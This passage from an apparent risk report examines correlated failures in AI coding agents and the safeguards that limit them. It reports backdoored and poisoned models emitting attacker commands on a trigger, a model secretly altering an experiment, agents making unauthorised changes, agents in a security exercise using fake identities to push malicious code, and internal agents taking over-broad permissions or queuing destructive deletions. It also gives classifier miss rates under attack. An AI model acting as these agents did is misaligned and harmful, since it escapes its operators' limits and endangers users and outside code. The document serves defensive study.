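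The shared part of the variance is proportional to the concentration index from the market-share calculations, so halving the index cuts the standard deviation by about 30%. The 50% rule would therefore reduce the spread noticeably, which makes Schneier's "little better than one" a bit harsh, but most of the spread would remain.

### How far the comparison with coding models goes

The point about identical backups applies almost unchanged to AI agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes "monoculture collapse", in which several agents built on the same model fail on the same input, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look confirmed. A company that has one copy of a model write code and another copy review it may have the equivalent of an identical backup server.

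The comparison with Slammer is weaker for repairs, because most coding models run on the supplier's computers. Slammer's victims had to install a patch themselves and had gone six months without doing so. A supplier can replace a hosted model for every customer without waiting for them to act. OpenAI did something similar when it rolled back a ChatGPT update that had made the assistant too agreeable, as *LLMs in Coding and their Impact on the Commercial Software Engineering Landscape* (2025) mentions.

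A bad version can spread just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's file did. That file visibly crashed computers, but a model that occasionally writes a security hole gives no such signal. Moore and colleagues similarly argued that if the Slammer worm had spread for ten minutes and then stopped, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many infected machines might never have been found.

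In *SolarWinds and Challenges in Patching*, Massacci and Jaeger debate what users should do when an update may itself be the attack. Massacci would give users a right to stay unpatched. That right would be hard to exercise with hosted models, because users can keep an old version only while the supplier offers it. They can't keep private copies of many leading models either, because suppliers don't release them for self-hosting, as *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) notes. Withdrawing a faulty model also interrupts everyone who depends on it, including users it hadn't harmed.

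Organisations that run open-weight models on their own computers are more like Windows users in 2003, because neither bad releases nor repairs reach them automatically.

**Settings and permissions.** Schneier's observation that installations differ applies strongly to coding agents, whose sandboxes and permissions vary widely. But many users keep the defaults, so this variety protects fewer people than might be expected from the number of available settings. A fault that gets past a popular product's default protections could affect most of that product's users.

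Model output also varies from run to run, which gives some protection that identical copies of Windows didn't have. In Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned agents, about half the answers omitted the attacker's command even when the user's request contained the trigger. But a developer who encounters the trigger every day will probably get an answer containing the command before long.

A fault in a hosted model doesn't need to spread from one user's computer to another's, so a mass failure doesn't require the cascades that worried Geer and colleagues. Those cascades could still happen, as Miasma and the agents' shared material in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise showed. Filters that stop them wouldn't protect against a fault that every copy of the model already contains.

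The biggest difference between a coding model and Windows is that the model writes software that other people run. If it writes a flaw into a popular package, everyone who installs the package is at risk, including people who have never used a coding agent, and replacing the model doesn't remove the flaw. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of the thousand most-starred projects on GitHub, warns that models can reproduce insecure patterns they learned from existing code.

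Attackers may find such flaws harder to exploit in bulk than a flaw in Windows, because the model doesn't write identical code in every project. How much this helps depends on the part of the program. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found that entries in data-science competitions had grown more alike in routine details but not in overall approach. If the same is true of ordinary software, an attacker would have more success searching for a bad default setting than for a flaw in a program's design.

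*AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) says that experts don't know whether AI-written code is safer or riskier than human code, so it would be wrong to count all of it as an added danger. But a model could lower the average number of flaws and still make a simultaneous failure more likely, because the average doesn't measure how correlated failures are across users.

### A worked estimate

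Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between coding agents' failures, so an assessor can't simply put a value into the formula. It is easier to suppose that a particular fault exists and then count the people it would reach. The percentages here are invented to show the method:

| Step | Share remaining | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in the group | | 10,000 |
| Used the faulty version that week | 25% | 2,500 |
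| Gave it work that brings out the fault | 10% | 250 |
| Received the harmful output | 50% | 125 |
| Had no safeguard that stopped it | 20% | 25 |

If such a fault has a 2% chance of occurring each year, it affects half a developer a year on average. That average is useless for planning, because in any year the group will have either no victims or about 25. Although the correlation between two developers in this example is only about 0.0025, a year with the fault has 50 times the average number of victims.

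The assessor should then redo the estimate, changing the assumptions most likely to be wrong at the same time. If all the safeguards use the same classifier and that classifier misses the fault, the last step removes nobody and 125 developers fail. If the fault also appears in all ordinary work instead of a tenth of it, the number rises to 1,250.

The assessor should separately count the people who run the developers' code. If one of the 25 developers maintains a package that 5,000 organisations install that week, those organisations could outnumber the developers by 200 to 1. The assessor should therefore identify in advance which developers publish widely used code and which model versions they use.

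## Checking whether a second model fails independently

Splitting developers across several model families makes a mass failure less likely only if the families don't tend to fail together. The same condition applies to having one model review code that another wrote. Engineers faced this problem with human programmers long before coding agents.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

By the 1980s, some safety-critical systems ran two separately written programs and compared their outputs. The Airbus A310 did this for its slats and flaps. With three or more programs, the system can take the majority answer, a method called N-version programming. The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If each of two programs fails on one input in 1,000, both would then fail together on only one input in a million.

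*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. At two universities, 27 students wrote the same program without discussing it with one another. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more.

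Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Many of the mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so using students from different universities didn't prevent them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder and lead different people to the same error. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

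In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents running 23 models in total. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | About 127 | 115 |
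| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

Most of the agents' faulty programs made the same mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different agent made shared failures only slightly less common. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same agent, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents.

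Voting reduced the average number of failed tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and a group can easily outvote one bad program. About 68% of the groups never failed. The others failed an average of 416 tests each, roughly as many as a typical faulty program, because two of the three members usually had the same fault and outvoted the third.

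### How often different models make the same error

The launch program is a single task, so its results may not apply to other work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports an early measurement on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice questions. It counts how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

In a test of 71 models on 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In another set, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second, so most of the agreement came from something else. More accurate models also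 agreed more on their errors, which makes it harder for a company to find a second model that is both good and different.

For code, the best evidence comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, independence predicts F₁F₂/T shared failures. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share about 1.2 failures. In the study, about two-thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than predicted.

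Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much this overlap reduced the benefit of voting. Groups of five programs that included different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. The benefit also depended on which models were combined. The best pair achieved 69%, while even the most reliable pair did slightly worse than its stronger member alone. The study didn't include the largest frontier models, and its contest problems had unusually clear instructions.

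Programs that look different can contain the same fault, so a company can't establish that two models fail independently by checking that their code looks different. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying mistake.

Similar-looking code is also weak evidence of a shared approach. Burtch analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 data-science contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026, comparing both their literal text and their apparent approach. After ChatGPT's release, the programs' text became more alike, though the average difference between them fell by less than a tenth. Burtch found no significant change in approach. Variable names and data-loading code converged, but choices of machine-learning method stayed varied.

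Submissions converged most clearly on the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9% of submissions that set a seed used 42, a programmers' joke that was already popular before AI assistants. The number is harmless, but it shows how widely an unexamined default can spread. Burtch suggests that people leave such details to the model while still choosing the method themselves. Approaches may vary less in ordinary software than in contests, because contests reward originality and a developer may only want a bug fixed.

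### What counts as too much agreement

A claim that models agree too often needs a baseline for how often independent models would agree. Suppose that two models each fail 20% of tasks. The simplest baseline predicts that both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But if half the tasks are easy and each model fails 2% of them, while the other half are hard and each fails 38%, the joint failure rate is

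½ × 0.02² + ½ × 0.38² ≈ 7.2%.

This is nearly twice the simple prediction, even though neither model's result on a given task affects the other's.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applied this objection to the multiple-choice data that Kim and colleagues had used. (Garg worked on both papers.) It estimated a difficulty for each possible answer, so that a tempting wrong answer counted as hard to reject. In the set with about 71 models, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some became slightly negative. In the larger set, the models still clustered by family and contributor.

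However, adjusting for difficulty can hide a real dependence, because the difficulty estimates come from the models themselves. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. OpenAI's models appeared almost uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but a correlation emerged as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, testing a varied set of models, and checking whether the conclusion holds under a different baseline.

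The cause of a joint failure doesn't matter when estimating losses, but it does when deciding what to change. In the example, both models fail together on 7.2% of tasks, so a company that budgets for 4% will underestimate its losses whatever the cause. If the overlap comes from shared training, a less closely related model may reduce it, but if the task is hard for every model, a clearer specification may help more.

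Question difficulty probably explains part of the overlap in the coding experiments too, since their simple baselines treat all tests as equally hard. Difficulty is less likely to explain why voting helped mixed groups more than single-model groups in Nogueira and colleagues' study, because both kinds of group faced the same problems.

### One model reviewing another

Suppose a reviewing model catches 90% of flaws in a general test but only 50% of the flaws that a particular writing model tends to make. If the writing model leaves 100 flaws in a project, 50 will get past the reviewer, five times the 10 expected if the two models failed independently.

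The 90% score can be accurate. The general test might contain 1,000 flaws, only 50 of them typical of the writing model. The reviewer misses 25 of those 50 and 75 of the other 950, for a total of 100. The writing model's typical flaws are too rare in the test to affect the score much, but they make up all the flaws in its own work.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls this factor of five the coincident-failure ratio:

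ratio = miss rate on the writer's own flaws ÷ miss rate on flaws from other sources.

Here the ratio is 50% ÷ 10% = 5. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the reviewer is unusually good at catching this writer's mistakes. The ratio describes a pair of models, so the same reviewer could score 5 with one writer and 1 with another. Even at 5, the review is useful because it removes half the flaws, but it is dangerous to rely on it to remove nine-tenths.

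Experiments on AI code review also show both benefits and shared blind spots. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, had one model write code while four copies of it, each with a different role, reviewed the code over five rounds. Each of the 280 tasks was an incomplete program designed to invite security holes. Review reduced the overall rate of vulnerabilities by up to 50%. But in the code that the reviewers considered ready to use, some types became more common, including unsafe web redirects and a flaw that lets outsiders write false entries in a program's logs.

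The problem persisted when the writer and reviewers came from different families, in all six pairings of three models. None of the three was a Claude or GPT model, so the result may not apply to the pairs that most companies would use. The reviewers also saw one another's comments between rounds and their scores converged, so it may be better to collect each reviewer's judgement before showing it the others'.

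*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviews by the model that wrote the work with reviews by a different model. One review of each kind together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the same model found 42.7%. The combined 56.7% was still lower than expected if the two reviewers missed errors independently. A single review by a different model was better than one by the original model for documents, but slightly worse for code.

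A reviewer that can edit code may also break it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by GPT-5.5, repairing 26 failures and breaking 5 working programs. With the roles reversed, GPT-5.5 repaired 3 failures and broke 13 working programs. Opus was the stronger writer, so GPT-5.5 had fewer failures to repair and more working programs to break. A weaker second model might still help by pointing out problems, but it probably shouldn't make the final decision on a stronger model's code.

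### Planted faults and learned tendencies

The measurements so far cover unintentional errors. These overlap partly because developers train their models on much of the same public code, and partly because some tasks are hard for every model. Backdoors may overlap less, because a backdoor that an insider plants in one company's model won't normally be in another company's. If a copy of the compromised model reviews the code, it has the same backdoor, and a trigger in a project file that both copies read could activate it in both.

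A reviewer from another family would therefore have no special reason to miss the planted flaw, and the ratio might be close to 1. Even then, the reviewer would still miss flaws at its usual rate, which was 10% in the example. The rate could be much higher for a deliberate flaw, because an attacker can choose a kind that reviewers of every family often miss.

Models from different developers can also have different harmful tendencies. In Lynch and colleagues' simulated laboratory, only Gemini 3.1 Pro often changed the experiment secretly. But models from four developers made unauthorised changes and disclosed them, so the tendency to overstep instructions was much more widely shared.

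Choosing another developer doesn't remove every connection. This table adapts Ghanem's list of what models may have in common:

| What the models share | What they may both inherit | Effect of choosing another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public text and code used in training | Common mistakes, or poisoned documents | Limited, though the other developer may filter its data differently |
| A base model, or training on the same model's output | Very similar errors, and possibly backdoors or harmful tendencies | Uncertain, because developers may not disclose these links |
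| The harness, instruction files and search tools | Injected text, or the same false information | None if both models run in the same setup |

If two companies collect the same poisoned text, it may still affect their models differently, as it did between Hu and colleagues' training runs. One model might learn a backdoor well and the other barely at all.

Training on another model's output is harder for a customer to discover. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An unusually high overlap is a good reason to ask a supplier where its model came from.

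Even very different models may not fail independently if they rely on the same information. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) cites an experiment in which several models voted on risky proposals. The models approved 62.9% of the proposals when they all read the same evidence, while checks that used independent sources approved 22.9%. A second model that reads only the first model's summary of a change would miss anything the summary leaves out.

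### Measuring overlap on your own code

An organisation can't measure how many flaws two reviewers both miss just by comparing what they find. Suppose one finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists, so together they have found 70. The second reviewer found 40 of the first one's 60, or two-thirds. If the two were independent, it would also have found two-thirds of all the flaws in the code. Its 50 finds would then imply a total of 75, with only 5 left to find. But if both tend to miss the same flaws, the number left could be far higher, and the organisation couldn't tell from the lists.

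The organisation therefore needs a set of flaws that it already knows about:

1. Collect flaws that the writing model really made, including ones that came to light through incidents, human reviewers or conventional scanning tools. Flaws that the reviewing model found itself would make it look better than it is.
2. Add flaws of the same types and similar difficulty from other sources, along with some correct code to measure false alarms.
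3. Remove any sign of who wrote each piece, and have the reviewing model examine all of it several times.
4. Divide the miss rate on the writing model's flaws by the miss rate on the others. Do this separately for each type of flaw, because two models may be independent on memory errors but share a weakness in checking users' permissions.

Step 2 matches difficulty because the writing model's remaining flaws may be hard for any reviewer to spot. As a further check, people or an unrelated model can review the same set. If they also miss the writing model's flaws five times as often, difficulty is a more likely explanation than a special link between the two models.

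The test needs a fairly large number of flaws. If the reviewer misses 50 of the writing model's 100 flaws and 20 of 200 other flaws, the ratio of the miss rates is 5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 8. With a fifth as many flaws and the same miss rates, the interval runs from about 2 to 14, which is too wide to distinguish a modest overlap from a severe one.

The organisation should also have the original model review the code twice, since repeated runs of one model can find different flaws. *We Fixed the Scorer First* describes a trial in which two model families each found flaws the other had missed, seven for one and three for the other. The trial did not repeat the review within either family, so some or all of the difference could have been chance. A second model contributes something of its own only if it finds more of the flaws the first review missed than another run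 of the original model does. The organisation should also use this difference to decide whether a second model is worth paying for.

Automatic model selection should be off during the test, or the two reviewers may be the same model. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes and keeping the test flaws confidential, because an attacker who knows them could look for flaws the test doesn't cover.

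## Choosing safeguards that limit a shared failure

A company that knows how much two models' mistakes overlap still has to decide whether to pay for the second model or put tighter limits on the first. The table compares adding a second model family with six other safeguards.

| Safeguard | Routes it helps with | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions and short-lived credentials | All four | Use of systems the task doesn't need, and of stolen keys after they expire | Harm within the permissions, including bad code | Setting up access, and tasks that stall without it |
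| Sandbox with limited network access | All four, if the faulty product doesn't also run the sandbox | Access to other projects and unapproved addresses | Bad code that developers merge as usual | Configuration for each new tool |
| Separation of untrusted text from actions | Injected text | Planted text that tries to choose the agent's actions | Faults in the model, and false information | Some tasks become impossible |
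| Approval by a person or classifier | Injected text, tampered models, learned tendencies | Plainly dangerous commands | Harmful actions that look routine | Interruptions, or extra model use |
| Independent code review | All four, when the harm is in the code | Flaws that the reviewer recognises | Anything the agent does before the review | Reviewers' time |
| Fixed versions and staged updates | Shared software, and new faults in a model | A bad release that would reach everyone at once | Faults already in the old version | Later repairs and improvements |
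| Second model family | Tampered models and learned tendencies, and some injected text | A failure of every developer's agent at once | Faults that both families share | A second product to buy and secure |

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its current task needs. An agent fixing a bug in the login code needs that code and its tests, but not the key to the customer database. Without that key, it can't copy customer records, even if an injected instruction, a bad plugin or a backdoor makes it try and nobody notices the attack.

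Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US recommend replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job is complete (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). A 90-day key stolen at a random point in its life will work for another 45 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour key. Even 30 minutes may be long enough to do damage, so the key should also give access to as little as possible.

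The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on agents in August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes one of the NCSC's suggestions, a proxy that adds the key to each request. The agent never sees the key, so it can't leak it, but it can still misuse the service. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity. This separates the agent's actions from the developer's in the logs and lets a firm disable all its agents without locking out the people who use them.

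Anthropic reports two internal incidents that show why permissions matter. In one, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full control of the cloud account. In the other, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier blocked both actions. Narrower permissions could also have prevented them, without needing a classifier to evaluate the commands.

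**Sandboxes.** The NCSC advises organisations to always run agents in a sandbox and, where possible, to block all network connections except those on an approved list. At the strictest of its four levels of network restriction, the agent has no outside connection and the model runs locally. This rules out models hosted by a supplier, so the firm would need an open-weight model.

Agents in a sandbox can still act against outsiders if they have an open internet connection. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity exercise, agents did this from 25 to 28 July, when a security alert exposed their actions. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute found no attempt to break out of the virtual machines that separated the agents from its other systems. It is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

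An approved list that included GitHub would not have been enough by itself, because the most serious attempt took place there. Most developers need GitHub, so the firm must also limit what an agent can do there, for example by letting it read public projects but not post to them.

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic describes them as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

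### Separating untrusted text from actions

CaMeL, a research design, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads untrusted material but has no tools, and returns only the information the plan calls for. Ordinary code then carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of information came from, so it can refuse to send a private file to an address that came from a web page.

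Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL achieves provable security on 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. CaMeL probably prevents an agent from finishing only some of the other 23%, because an unprotected agent would fail some of those tasks as well.

AgentDojo consists of jobs such as handling email and payments, where the request often makes the plan clear. A coding agent usually has to read an error message or a file before it knows what to change, so a fixed plan suits it less well. A firm could still use part of the idea by having one agent, with no credentials, read public bug reports and fill in a short form for a second agent that can edit the code. The six agencies similarly recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them.

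Even perfect separation would not protect against a faulty planning model, which could write a harmful plan without reading any hostile text.

### Deciding who approves an action

Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this prevents developers from starting a large task and walking away. Many developers avoid the interruptions by running agents on auto-accept, according to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*.

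People who leave approval prompts on pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The same experiment shows that a person adds little to the classifier at this kind of prompt. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of them. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116.

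People may review an agent's actions better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts. Users may reject a plan because it is clumsy, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it suggests that they read the plans. The six agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records.

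The evidence favours automatic review for routine commands. In the Trajectory Labs test, Codex's automatic reviewer reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts against the Claude models tested succeeded. Apollo Research, a safety company, built harder attacks to expose weaknesses in the Claude Code classifier. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

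Automatic review may also increase output. Among Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. The most active developers may have adopted auto mode first, which would explain some of the difference, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work.

A classifier from the same model family as the agent may share its faults, so it should supplement fixed limits on permissions and network access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC similarly warns organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into the model or the agent's software.

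### Reviewing the code

Limits on an agent's actions can't detect security holes in the code it is supposed to write. An agent can add a hole to auth.ts while making a change the developer requested, without using any forbidden file or network address, and the hole then reaches customers with that change.

The cheapest extra check is a static analyser, a program that checks code against fixed rules. Ghanem argues that such tools can restore independence for the types of flaw they cover, because their blind spots don't come from a model's training. They are much less useful for finding design mistakes. If a program shows invoices to the wrong customers, a general-purpose tool can't detect the error because its rules don't specify who should see them.

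More ambitious automatic review can also be affordable. Ghanem cites the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which systems working without people found 54 of 63 artificial flaws in software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The result may not hold for flaws that a coding agent leaves in a new program.

Human reviewers still matter. In the institute's exercise, the agent used fake identities to press for approval of malicious code, but the maintainer refused it. UK AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Reviewers should also form their own view before they read an AI review, because their judgement is no longer independent afterwards, as Ghanem points out.

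Nobody can give every change that much attention. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)* (2026) recommends more review, testing and approval as the risk rises. An internal prototype that uses no sensitive data needs less scrutiny than a login system that handles personal information.

### Updating in stages

With staged updates, a small group gets each new version first while everyone else stays on the old one. The CrowdStrike outage shows what can happen when a bad file goes to everyone at once. For a coding agent, the firm should pin the versions of the harness, the plugins and, where the supplier allows it, the model.

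A larger first group is more likely to encounter rare faults. Suppose 25 developers try a new version for a week. If a fault affects 10% of users in that time, the chance that at least one of the 25 encounters it is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. For a fault that affects 1% of users, the chance is about 22%. Someone must also notice the problem, which is harder with a subtle security hole.

The six agencies also recommend being able to return to a version known to work, though with a hosted model that option may last only months.

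### Limits or a second model family

Limits on permissions and network access restrict harmful actions whatever their cause, but they don't stop bad code from getting through. Adding a second model family reduces the harm from both when one family fails, because it reduces reliance on a single model.

Suppose that 500 developers use one model, and a fault in it makes 100 of their agents do harm in the same week. Sixty try a harmful action and 40 write a security flaw. Suppose also that limits on what agents can do stop 80% of the harmful actions, that review catches half the flaws, and that a second model family never has a fault in the same week as the first. These numbers are invented, and the last assumption overstates the benefit of diversity.

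| Arrangement | Harmful actions | Security flaws | Total in a bad week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, no added safeguards | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| One family with limits | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Two families, split equally | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| One family with limits and review | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Two families with limits and review | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Over many years, limits alone reduce the total harm by nearly half, while a second model family alone does not reduce it, although the two safeguards look almost equally good. A second family that is equally prone to faults makes bad weeks half as harmful but twice as common, as with two operating systems. It also brings another harness and another set of plugins, each with its own faults.

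Most firms should therefore start with limits, then add review. A second model family makes more sense once both are in place, or if the firm can't tolerate all its developers stopping work at once.

### A firm of 500 developers

Imagine that all 500 use the same agent with their own permissions. The firm also runs 20 unattended agents that can release software to customers. A sensible order would be:

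1. **Make it possible to stop every agent.** The NCSC says organisations should be able to do this immediately, and that it may mean cutting network access and the connection to the model as well as ending the program. The firm should practise it once in the first few days. It costs little and helps if any later safeguard fails.
2. **Restrict the 20 release agents.** Each gets its own identity and short-lived keys, and a person approves every release. One bad release could reach all the firm's customers, and changing 20 accounts is much quicker than changing 500.
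3. **Put the developers' agents in sandboxes.** A group of 25 tries the settings first and reports which connections its work needs. The firm then applies the settings to everyone and removes keys for live systems from developers' machines. Central control is realistic at this size, since Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. The same 25 can try new versions before everyone else.
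4. **Replace most approval prompts with automatic review.** At 50 prompts each per day, the developers make 25,000 decisions. Ten seconds for each adds up to about 69 hours of work a day. People should keep the few decisions that are hard to reverse.
5. **Increase review of sensitive code.** If each developer produces four changes a week, an extra hour on all 2,000 would occupy 50 full-time reviewers. Limiting it to the 5% that affect logins, payments or releases would take 100 hours, or two to three people. Static analysers can check the rest.
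6. **Add a second model family in a limited role.** It can review the 100 sensitive changes if tests show that it finds flaws the first model misses. A few developers should also use it regularly, so that the firm can keep working if the supplier withdraws its main model.

The order depends on what the firm makes. If other companies install its code in their own products, step 5 should move ahead of step 3, because most of the people at risk are outside the firm.

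Official advice is stricter than this plan. The six agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude work on payments or logins. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports that the NCSC considers the risks of AI-generated code "intolerable" for many organisations. A firm that already depends on agents may be unwilling to stop, but it can at least keep unattended agents away from sensitive systems until the first five steps are complete.

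### What a firm can't do alone

None of these steps reduces the chance that the supplier's model is faulty in the first place. Firms can ask for protection against that in their contracts, but model developers have to provide it, and governments can set minimum standards:

| Task | A customer can | A model developer can | A government can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Ask for records in its contract | Record where training data came from and who changed it | Set a standard for those records |
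| Security of weights | Check its own copy of an open model | Restrict access, and sign approved weights | Set security rules and warn of likely intruders |
| Outside audits | Ask for the results | Give auditors access to models, data and staff | Require audits and set standards for auditors |
| Incident reporting | Tell the supplier what happened | Warn affected customers, with versions and dates | Set deadlines and combine reports from different firms |

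Developers also decide how models learn to write code. In March 2026 the head of the NCSC said coding tools must be "designed and trained from the outset" so they don't introduce or spread vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*.

In October 2026, US agencies made recommendations on some of the developers' duties, after several companies' models had broken into real organisations during tests that summer. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies want companies to admit independent auditors, set policies for shutting down a model or test, and involve executives in decisions to pause or restart work. The agencies also caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Earlier that month, METR's president had told Congress that companies rely almost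 solely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read.

The guidance is voluntary and mainly covers test environments, so it gives customers little assurance about the coding agents they use. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, for audits when they could use established security firms. Security firms have more experience with break-ins, but checking a model for hidden tendencies takes different skills, so a thorough audit may need both kinds of auditor.

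The institute's handling of its own incident is a good example of how to report one. It told GitHub before publishing, helped remove what the agents had left behind, and disclosed the number of runs affected and its own mistakes. By contrast, the four companies affected by Plugin4Shell had published no security advisory when the flaw became public. A firm with 500 developers may see only one odd result from a faulty model and dismiss it as chance. A national reporting scheme could connect that result with similar ones elsewhere if firms include the exact model version in their reports.

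## Finding and repairing the code a compromised model wrote

When a supplier withdraws a faulty model, the code the model wrote stays in customers' projects, and programs built from that code keep running. Security researchers have worried since the 1970s about a similar problem with compilers, which translate source code (the text programmers write) into executables (the files computers run).

### A flaw that the source code doesn't show

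In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described altering a compiler so that it added a back door to the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the change, so Thompson made the compiler add the same alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself, and then deleted them from the source. Each new compiler still contained the alterations, although its source code was clean.

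Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson tried an altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected the attack. The compiler never left the company.

Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." That is too strict to follow, since almost nobody writes their own compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offers a practical check that uses a second compiler. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was made by compiling its own source, and the check has three steps:

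1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated, trusted compiler. The result has different machine code from the suspect, but it should behave in the same way.
2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit. If the suspect is honest, the two should be identical, because compilers that behave in the same way produced both from the same source.

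Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC. The method requires the compiler to always produce the same output from the same input. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source for malicious code.

Shared mistakes undermined the experiments with separately written programs, but they matter much less for Wheeler's check. Those programs had to agree on a million inputs, while the check uses only the compiler's source. Two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to contain the same hidden, self-copying change by accident.

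### Why the check doesn't carry over to a model

Two uncompromised models asked to fix auth.ts will probably write different fixes, and both may be correct, so a difference between them isn't evidence of tampering. Source code specifies what a compiler should do precisely enough to compare outputs exactly, but a request to a coding agent has many acceptable answers.

Customers have one advantage over Thompson's victims. A coding model writes source code, which people and other tools can read. Flaws in that code may be hard to spot, but customers can repair them without repairing the model.

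*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) applies Thompson's argument to agents. Monperrus had Claude Code write a simple coding agent from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then wrote a working version of itself from the same specification. He warns that a compromised model could silently affect every program generated this way.

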